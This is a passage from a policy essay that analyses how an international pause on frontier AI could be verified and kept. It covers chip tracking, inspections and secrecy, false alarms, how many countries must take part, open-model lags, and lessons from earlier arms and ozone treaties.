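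The parties could also adjust what they permit as a breakout gets faster. *AI breakout time*, a forum post of September 2026, proposes defining a pause by how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones. It recommends aiming for two to three years, so that the true figure is at least one year even if the estimate is badly off. Countries could allow stronger models if they held fewer chips, or more chips if they accepted weaker models. When methods improved, overseers would lower the permitted level and might order developers to destroy existing models. Each reduction would restore the time to respond but take something away from countries that have complied. If it lowers C, those countries will need a longer window.

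## Can cheating be detected in time, and at what cost to secrecy?

So far we have assumed that the parties can raise the chance of detection by spending more. In practice it also depends on what inspectors can observe and how much each country is willing to show them, since an inspection that exposes cheating can also expose other secrets.

### What inspectors could observe

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that declared data centres do the work their owners report, and also rule out unreported large-scale work. A cheater will pick whichever method is less likely to be caught, so strong checks on declared sites don't make up for a poor search for hidden ones. Large-scale here means thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and the paper's methods may not work for anything smaller.

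Most of the available evidence is more useful for checking a cap than a pause.

| Evidence | What it can reveal about a cap | What it can reveal about a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Whether a country has enough chips for a forbidden run | How fast it could break out |
| Power use and location of data centres | Where a forbidden run could take place | The same, but not whether research continues |
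| Records of computing work | The size of each declared run | Whether declared sites train or test better systems |
| Staff and whistleblowers | Undeclared runs and sites | Forbidden research, even if it needs few chips |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and purchases | Hidden research teams |

New chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and later check a random sample. If 1% of the registered chips had gone missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, no matter how many chips were registered.

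But a sample cannot reveal chips that nobody registered. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million. If those were as powerful as H100s, 1.3% of them would be enough for the 13,000-chip breakout in the earlier example.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images, which is roughly the power that 10,000 H100s draw. It missed all four of the smaller ones in the sample, since small sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. This is a single study based on public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 80% chance of finding 10,000 chips in the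 earlier illustration may therefore be too high.

Inspectors can check a record of computing work by repeating randomly chosen stretches of a training run on computers they trust and comparing the results. Power meters can show whether the chips did more work than the records account for. These measurements are imprecise, and a 5% margin of error would let a site with 100,000 chips use 5,000 of them for unrecorded work without being detected.

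A pause also forbids research into better methods, which may leave little trace in any of these records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could monitor both. It also says AI will probably automate much of this research, which would leave fewer people to interview.

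A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each of 300 people who knew had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 95%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. Developers still need large teams. Baker and colleagues count 529 named contributors to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's consent, but outsiders find it hard to judge their evidence.

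### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement by itself. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The other three use security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use.

Governments could start using the people-based layers at short notice, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Chip security is the most worrying problem. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its and AMD's versions of the relevant technology. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each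 would cost $120 billion. Fitting external devices to existing chips is another option, but inspectors might need millions of them.

Little money has gone into solving these problems. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach, and $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for security mechanisms in chips. A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for tracking and monitoring chips as unfinished. They also compared eight earlier proposals and found that these focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. They expect efforts to find hidden sites to fail first as forbidden systems need fewer chips.

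AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read messages, code and records of computing jobs, and question staff. They would need no new technology, because companies already log most of this material. The article therefore disagrees with sceptics who think an agreement may have to wait for years of technical research.

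This is convincing for companies that both sides know about. For hidden projects, the essay relies on chip sales, satellite images and electricity data, which have the gaps already described. Inspectors would also see nearly everything an AI company knows.

### Why a country may refuse to be watched

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why countries keep arming when an agreement could leave all of them better off. They think fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a country could prove its honesty by opening every site to inspectors. But the inspectors would also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race.

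In one model, country B might arm in secret and country A monitors it. The monitoring must be good enough to deter B, and must be better if B could arm faster or would gain more from arming. But it must not reveal so much that A would do better by turning on B than by keeping the agreement, because B would foresee that and refuse. If deterring B takes more monitoring than B can safely allow, there is no agreement.

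The running example can show both limits. Suppose complete transparency would add *g* to what A gets if it abandons the agreement, and a detection chance of *q* adds *gq*. A then keeps the agreement only if R + *gq* is no more than C. Together with the earlier compliance condition, this gives

(T − C)/(T − R) ≤ *q* ≤ (C − R)/*g*.

If *g* is 3, the chance of detection has to be between 32% and 50%. If *g* is 5, the upper limit drops to 30% and no level of monitoring works. Coe and Vaynman's own model is more flexible because A can also offer B better terms. In an appendix, they show that their main results still hold when both countries can arm.

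In Gan, monitoring also has an upper limit, but the limit comes from its expense. Coe and Vaynman think this expense is usually negligible compared with the cost of arming or war. If they are right, cheaper inspections won't help much unless they also reveal fewer secrets.

Their most surprising result is that an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed no other secrets, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would immediately see B start to arm and would be no worse off than if it had never made a deal. This doesn't fully apply to an AI pause, because A has stopped its own programme and may need months to restart it.

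### What happened in Iraq, between the wars and in the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three very different settings, including Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes but continued to obstruct inspectors. Almost all the obstructed visits were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

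Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not agree to limit armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which allowed each side to count missiles without entering the other's territory. Satellites were not enough for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because it covered mobile missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory exit that could recognise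 a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

The internal documents show that officials worried about secrecy and sometimes turned down inspections because of it. It is harder to tell how often this decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That is the total for the races, and the part that better protection of secrets could have prevented may be much smaller.

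### A ban without inspectors

Countries can also sign a ban without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and outsiders could not determine the cause while it denied them access. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

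Relying too much on whistleblowers is risky. The earlier calculation treats each person's decision to speak as independent, but a police state can frighten everyone into silence at once. In Iraq, the United States and the inspectors discovered much of the biological programme only because Saddam's son-in-law happened to defect.

The Biological Weapons Convention survived the Soviet violation partly because the United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not think it needed them. The payoff from a Soviet breakout was therefore relatively small. Governments that expect a decisive advantage from AI are unlikely to accept a ban on the same basis.

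### Inspecting a data centre without reading its secrets

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most threatening where the limited activity shares a site with other secrets. This is a serious problem for AI data centres, which hold the weights of trained models, the numbers a thief could copy to run the models elsewhere. Some data centres may also process military plans or intelligence.

Confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips, might let inspectors test a model without seeing it. Both sides first examine the test program. The company then supplies its model and the inspectors supply their questions, both encrypted so that only that program can read them. The chip runs the test and signs the result, and the inspectors may learn only whether the model passed. The UK AI Security Institute has tried something similar with Anthropic. But a government that controls the building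 where the chips are kept has many opportunities to tamper with them, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break existing versions of confidential computing.

Another option is a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspected country controls what information leaves the building, and the inspectors provide and secure the machines inside. Like the INF sensor, it lets inspectors get the answer to an agreed question while revealing little else. Nobody has yet shown that it would work for AI between rival states.

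Military data centres are harder to include. The parties could exempt them, but a government could then move forbidden training there. The parties could instead allow only rough measurements, such as total power use, which may distinguish training a model from running one. Baker and colleagues think such measurements are useful supporting evidence but too coarse to establish compliance by themselves.

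AI Frontiers argues instead that full access would do companies little harm because states can already steal most of their secrets. If so, *g* is small for commercial research, though probably not for military work. Inspectors who take the leader's methods home would also speed up the catch-up that Gan simulates, which would shorten the response window.

### When the alarm is false

Suppose there is a 2% chance in any given year that B is cheating. Inspectors raise an alarm in 90% of the years in which it cheats and in 5% of the years in which it complies. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that B is cheating when they raise an alarm:

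(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%.

In a thousand such years, the inspectors would raise 67 alarms, and 49 of them would be false. The inspectors are usually right about B, but B cheats so rarely that most of their alarms are false.

A lower threshold for raising an alarm makes this worse. In the table, the 2% chance of cheating stays the same.

| Violations that cause an alarm | Honest years with an alarm | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance of a false alarm in ten honest years |
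|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 59% | 10% |
| 90% | 5% | 27% | 40% |
| 99% | 15% | 12% | 80% |

All three systems would deter cheating in the running example. But if every alarm ended the agreement, the most sensitive system would probably end it within ten years even if nobody cheated. False alarms also reduce the benefit of complying. If an honest country has a 15% chance of being forced back into the race by a false alarm, the detection chance needed to deter cheating rises from 32% to 42%.

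A's best response to an alarm depends on its options. Under the thresholds in the earlier example, A should return to the race only if the chance that B is cheating is at least 79%. A 27% chance is far below that, but it is just high enough to justify disabling B's programme if A can do so with little loss to itself.

If a second, equally accurate check also finds a violation, the chance that B is cheating rises to 87%, which is enough to justify a return to the race. The two checks must be independent, because a second check that relies on the same faulty sensor adds no information. Requiring both checks to find a violation also means that inspectors confirm only 81% of violations instead of 90%.

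Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an unclear finding in steps. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate the site, and then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers before anyone imposes a serious penalty. But as the Iraqi case shows, an honest government may refuse closer monitoring for reasons of its own, and its rival may take the refusal as proof of cheating.

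### A harder standard when the payoffs shift

The payoff shifts considered at the start raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, and some also lower the amount of monitoring that is safe. The table applies these two limits to each shift. The last column assumes that better protection of secrets has halved the amount inspections add to A's payoff from abandoning the agreement.

| Change | Detection needed | Highest safe level (*g* = 3) | Highest safe level (*g* = 1.5) |
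|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 50% | 100% |
| T rises from 3.2 to 4.0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| R rises from 1.0 to 1.6 | 44% | 30% | 60% |
| C falls from 2.5 to 2.0 | 55% | 33% | 67% |

With *g* at 3, a more valuable breakout leaves no room between the limits, and the other two shifts make an agreement impossible. With *g* at 1.5, an agreement is possible in every row. Research on confidential inspections could therefore matter even while the original inspections are good enough, because the parties may need better ones after the payoffs shift.

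Better training methods also make cheating harder to detect, because inspectors have to search smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100s. Suppose one site is illegal and inspectors wrongly suspect 1% of the others. They would have about 10 false leads if they searched 1,000 large sites, but about 200 if they searched 20,000 sites of all sizes, and they would also be less likely to have noticed the illegal one.

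Investigating these leads takes time that the parties may not have. If each check takes four months, two fit into the 12-month response window at the start of Gan's pause, but only one fits into the seven months that remain by month 18. A would then have to either act on a single alarm that is probably false or wait for confirmation until it was too late to respond.

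## How many countries must take part, and what if more become capable?

The examples so far have involved only two countries. A treaty between the United States and China would leave every other country free to continue developing frontier AI. Economists have studied this problem mainly in environmental treaties, where a country benefits from cleaner air whether or not it helped to clean it.

### Why large environmental treaties tend to achieve little

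*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) analyzes treaties that are stable because no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that when many countries share a resource, such treaties achieve little more than having no treaty would. Large treaties tend to survive only when countries have little to gain from cooperating.

An example simpler than Barrett's models gives the same result. Ten countries each decide whether to cut emissions. Cutting costs a country 10 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of *b*, which is less than 10, so no country cuts alone. Treaty members do what is best for them as a group, so they cut if *b* times the number of members is at least 10.

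Suppose *b* is 6. Two members will cut, because each loses 10 by cutting and gains 12 from the two cuts, for a net gain of 2. If one left, the other would stop cutting and both would net 0, so neither leaves. An outsider would lose 10 by joining and gain only another 6, so none joins. With all ten countries in the treaty, each would net 50, but a country that left would get 54 from the other nine cuts. The large treaty therefore shrinks until only two members remain.

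| Benefit of one cut to each country (*b*) | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain from that treaty | Total gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 35 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, all ten countries stay because cutting is barely worthwhile even when all ten do it. If one left, the other nine would each get 9.9 from cutting at a cost of 10, so they would stop.

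### One project can undo everyone's restraint

The danger from frontier AI may depend on the single most advanced project. MIRI argues that one reckless project outside an agreement would cancel out every member's restraint. By contrast, emissions add up, so a treaty to cut them does some good even with only two members.

This makes a large agreement easier to keep in one respect. Suppose each of ten countries loses 10 by holding back, and gains 60 only if all ten do so. A country that leaves then falls from a net 50 to 0 instead of rising to 54. It cannot benefit from the others' restraint without holding back itself, so the agreement can be both large and valuable. Leaving is attractive only if the country expects to gain something by advancing, which is the temptation T in the running example.

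But each country now has to trust all the others. In this example, it should hold back only if the chance that all nine others will hold back is at least one in six (about 17%). If it thinks each is 95% likely to hold back, independently of the rest, that chance is 63%. If it thinks each is 80% likely, the chance is only 13%, and it does better to advance.

How many countries an agreement needs depends on the danger it addresses. Criminals can do more harm as the number of capable models available to them grows, somewhat as climate damage grows with emissions, so an agreement among only some countries would still reduce that harm. Such an agreement helps prevent loss of control over a superintelligence only if nobody outside it can build one. It therefore has to include every country that could build a superintelligence while the agreement is in force, but it can leave out the rest.

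### Two countries, the chip suppliers or everyone

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A two-country deal would therefore give the parties time to bring in others.

Even an agreement between just two countries would have to bind many developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. China's government would have to restrain every Chinese company that could reach the level the agreement forbids.

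| Agreement | Who might still break out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Third countries that can buy enough chips | The next developer catches up |
| The same two plus the chip-supplying states | Countries with large stocks of chips or their own factories | Each supplier can demand a price |
| Nearly every country | Secret projects and a few holdouts | Negotiation and monitoring take longer and cost more |

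An agreement among chip-supplying states can be small because few companies make the essential parts. Besides TSMC in Taiwan and the Korean and American memory makers, MIRI points to the American companies that design most AI chips and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that etch the finest circuits. If China, the United States and their close allies took part, no other country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI chips.

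This gives the suppliers bargaining power. In the running example, the United States and China share a surplus of 3, or 1.5 each. Suppose Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are also indispensable and get nothing from the pause itself. An equal five-way split gives each country 0.6, so each large country's payoff drops from 2.5 to 1.6. Deterring either of them from cheating would then require a 73% chance of detection instead of 32%. Suppliers that fear advanced AI, or depend on the United States or China for security, would probably settle for less.

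A near-universal treaty leaves fewer countries where forbidden research could continue. Under a smaller treaty, researchers could move to a country that has not signed, or a member could secretly run the research there. But small countries may hesitate to join if they have to help pay for monitoring. MIRI expects the founding members to bear most of that cost early on, when a few members must monitor many outsiders.

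### What each new capable country does to the agreement

As a breakout needs fewer chips, more countries and companies can afford one. The 13,000 H100s in the earlier example would cost about $400 million at the price that Scher and colleagues give. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, about 360 chips would be enough after two years, and they would cost $11 million. Most governments and many companies could pay that, but they would also need a willing seller and people who know how to use the chips.

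Knowledge also spreads between developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how developers put more effort into copying a breakthrough once they know it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, with little public information to work from.

In the running example, suppose each other country that could break out has a 5% chance of doing so before anyone can respond. If one does, a country that has kept its promise gets S (0.6), and a country that was already cheating gets R (1.0).

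| Other countries able to break out | Chance that none does | Value of complying | Detection chance that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.4 | 33% |
| 5 | 77% | 2.1 | 37% |
| 10 | 60% | 1.7 | 44% |
| 20 | 36% | 1.3 | 64% |
| 30 | 21% | 1.0 | 98% |

With 30 others, complying is worth barely more than racing, even though no country has become less trustworthy. A government might then leave simply because it no longer expects the agreement to protect it. The table probably exaggerates the problem because it holds R constant. A race among 30 countries would be more dangerous than one between two, which would lower R and make governments more willing to stay.

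### How far behind are the others?

According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A third country can start from these models instead of training its own, so how far open models trail the frontier matters more for that country than how far China does.

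In May 2026 Epoch AI put that lag at an average of four months on its general index of capability. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open model has to score higher.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by the UK AI Security Institute, found that the best open model at hacking was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It did about as well as an American model from February on 70 short tasks, and matched one from November 2025 in longer simulated attacks on computer networks. That put it four to seven months behind, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that Z.ai's next model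 was six to seven months behind, so the evidence doesn't show that the gap in hacking ability is still closing.

A strong result on one kind of task can make the gap look smaller. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had nearly erased the American lead, citing its first-rate scores in a type of web programming. But later British and American tests of the model's hacking ability fitted the pattern of a four-to-seven-month lag, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

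These measures probably understate the real lead. They leave out unreleased models, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead over China to account for them. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April.

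The measures also don't show how fast a trailing country would advance without a leader to learn from. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that leading American developers have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones. That alone should put them 13 months ahead, but Chinese developers make up half of that lead by training on the output of American models. If the United States and China paused, a third country would lose both of its sources of new methods and models, and might need longer than the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect.

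It would still keep the models already published, and AISI points out that others can remove the safeguards on these models. A pause should therefore cover the release of existing closed models as well as the training of new ones. China produces many of the leading open models, so its participation would help more than you would expect from its rank behind the United States.

Governments may not act on these numbers. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Qian argues that fear of losing makes people overreact to selective signs of Chinese progress, such as its abundant electricity. A third country could cause similar alarm with one impressive model, long before it could break out.

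### Bringing outsiders in or holding them back

Members can penalize countries that stay outside. In the emissions example with *b* at 6, a country that leaves the full treaty gains 4, so a trade penalty of more than 4 would keep all ten in and raise the total gain from 100 to 500. A penalty that comes from members refusing to trade grows as more countries join. If each member's refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.9, the outsider gains by joining only once five other countries are members, so the treaty may stay at two members or grow to ten.

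Penalties also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with countries that had not joined, but it covered a narrow group of chemicals, whereas AI services may soon be part of almost everything countries trade.

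MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-members and refuse to sell them chips or chipmaking equipment. Countries that join would get access to the members' data centres for approved uses, and poorer ones would get technical help. If a non-member still tried to build superintelligence, members would move from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware. Such threats are more believable against a small country than against China, though they carry the risks of sabotage already described.

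The main objection to exclusion, already raised against American chip controls, is that it drives outsiders to build their own supply chains. China is trying to reproduce every step of chip-making and has found ways to do more with fewer chips. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, concludes that open models have let Chinese developers work close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power. If an outsider succeeds in making its own chips, the members lose their means of pressuring it and their knowledge of how many chips it has.

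MIRI replies that progress in China has been slow because the technology is so complex, and that existing chips wear out and become obsolete. The controls also seem to have some effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. MIRI's reply is weak for a coalition that tries to shut China out, but much stronger if China is a member, since no remaining outsider has comparable industry, money and engineers.

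Whether it is safer to exclude a country or give it supervised access also depends on how long the agreement must last. Suppose an excluded country would need ten years to make its own chips, while one with access to members' data centres would not try. Exclusion would be safer for a five-year pause, because it denies the country chips and experience. For a halt of several decades, supervised access would be safer, provided that members can see what the country does with the chips and can cut off its access. But an outsider may not want to depend on that access for decades. MIRI also concedes that better methods could eventually cancel out the members' advantage in chips, though it thinks a country with few chips would need many years to find them.

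## What happened to earlier treaties when the payoffs changed?

Rival governments have kept self-enforcing agreements before, sometimes for decades. Five of these agreements limited, respectively, battleships, missile defences, missiles, nuclear warheads and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and only the ozone treaty is still in force.

| Treaty | In force | What shifted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
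| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan expected more from building freely | Japan gave two years' notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States valued missile defence more and feared Russia's response less | The United States gave six months' notice |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | Other countries, above all China, built the banned missiles | The United States left, citing Russian violations |
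| New START | 2011–2026 | China's arsenal grew and relations with Russia collapsed | It expired |
| Montreal Protocol | Since 1989 | Substitutes made compliance cheaper | The parties tightened it |

### Japan and the 60% ratio

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that they could hardly afford. On 6 February 1922 in Washington, they joined France and Italy in signing a treaty that capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

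Japan accepted 60% of the American tonnage, although its naval planners thought they needed 70% to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return. Without a treaty, the much richer United States could have outbuilt Japan. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan.

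The parties to the 1922 naval treaty could adjust its terms, but only if all of them agreed. At a conference in London in 1930, they agreed not to start any replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, according to the text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* on NavWeaps. The 1922 treaty had limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not total cruiser tonnage, so navies had competed in cruisers instead of battleships. In London, the United States, Britain and Japan capped that total too. Japan was allowed about 70% of the American tonnage in smaller warships but only about 60% in the heaviest cruisers. Many of its naval officers were furious, and the London treaty caused a political crisis in Tokyo.

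On 29 December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the 1922 treaty, two days before the earliest deadline. Its ambassador, Saito, explained that his government wanted to end the ratio system and abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels" (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. The United States held that countries should have equal security rather than equal armaments (reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge*, 1935). Secretary of State Hull expressed regret but accepted that any nation could decline to renew a treaty (*Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*).

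Saito said that Japan had no intention of "naval aggrandisement". But its navy had already asked for designs for what became the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, when the treaty limit was 35,000.

Historians disagree about why Japan changed course. Sadao Asada emphasises a struggle inside the Japanese navy, in which opponents of the treaties forced out officers who supported them. Emily Goldman puts more weight on the wider political settlement of 1922, which had made the naval limits acceptable. Japan's occupation of Manchuria in 1931 helped destroy that settlement. In Asada's account, different people came to judge what a naval arms race would bring, while in Goldman's, the agreement itself became worth less to Japan.

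Either way, Japan's leaders badly overestimated what they could gain without limits, and Katō had been right about the race. In 1940 the US Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships in a single law, four times Japan's battleship allowance under the treaty.

### When the other side is unlikely to respond

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972 to limit defences against long-range missiles. If one side could shoot down most of the other's missiles that survived a first strike, it might be tempted to attack, so both agreed to remain vulnerable. Each country could have two defensive sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each, according to DefenceTalk. The treaty had no end date, but a party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

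The United States gave up little by accepting this limit at first, because interceptors worked poorly. In 1976 it shut down its only site within months of completing it.

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. The diplomatic notes, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cite two changes since 1972. First, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the United States had a cooperative relationship with Russia. Second, other states and terrorist groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and several states were developing long-range missiles. Missile defence had therefore become more valuable to the United States, and a hostile Russian response had become less likely.

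The formula for cheating also applies to an open withdrawal, which the rival doesn't need to detect, if *q* is the chance that the rival responds by racing. With the payoffs of the running example, leaving is worthwhile if that chance is below 32%. Vladimir Putin's response suggested that the chance was low. In a statement sent to the United Nations with *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (Lavrov, 2001), he called the decision mistaken but said that it did not threaten Russia and that Russia had long been able to overcome missile defences.

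Russia had tried to deter the United States from leaving the ABM Treaty. When the Russian parliament ratified the START II arms reduction treaty in 2000, it made an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a ground for leaving START II, as the text in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) shows. Russia carried out this threat in June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended. But START II had never entered into force, and both presidents wanted to cut their arsenals to roughly 2,000 warheads anyway, so the United States lost little.

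Critics doubt that the new threats required the United States to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Bush had called for moving beyond the treaty months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the attackers used airliners rather than missiles. By 2017 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors, fewer than half the number the treaty allowed at one site, though the treaty also banned defending the whole country. An amendment might have been enough, but Russia had rejected one proposed by the Clinton administration.

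In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defences and described them as a response to the American withdrawal.

### Russian violations and Chinese missiles

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019). Because the treaty banned a whole class of weapons, it had no numerical limit that the parties could adjust. They could have brought in more countries, and in 2007 the United States and Russia jointly invited others to join, but the countries that were building such missiles did not want to give them up.

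In 2014 the United States concluded that Russia had violated the INF Treaty by developing a cruise missile, the 9M729 (Congressional Research Service, 2019). An American statement reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019) says the violations went back to at least the mid-2000s. *United States Withdraws from INF Treaty* (Dahlgren, 2019) notes that Russia denied them. Russia made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no party had the right to check these claims by inspection.

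The United States waited more than four years after finding Russia in violation before it gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019. Throughout that time, Russia had the missile while the United States kept to the treaty. Because detection had not led to a prompt response, even a high chance of detection may have done little to deter Russia.

The United States and Russia blame each other for the end of the INF Treaty. US Defense Secretary Mark Esper called the US withdrawal a direct result of Russia's repeated violations (*Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty*, 2019). The Russian Foreign Ministry said the United States had initiated the treaty's end (TASS, *Pompeo says US quits INF Treaty*, 2019). The Arms Control Association reported that neither side seriously tried to save the treaty after Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave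 it.

China may have mattered as much as Russia's violation in the US decision to leave the INF Treaty. Trump had also complained that the treaty put the United States at a disadvantage because China was free to build what it banned. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty had China been a party. Before the withdrawal took effect, the Pentagon requested nearly $100 million to develop three new missile systems beyond the treaty's limits, according to the Arms Control Association. It tested a banned type of missile 16 days after the withdrawal and sent a launcher to the Philippines in 2024, where missiles would have been of little use if the only aim was to restore Russian compliance. But China had been building such missiles since the 1990s, and the United States had stayed in the treaty. A plausible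 reading is that the United States wanted to leave partly because of China and used Russia's violation to justify it.

### What has replaced New START?

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it only once, by up to five years, which they did in 2021. Each could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026).

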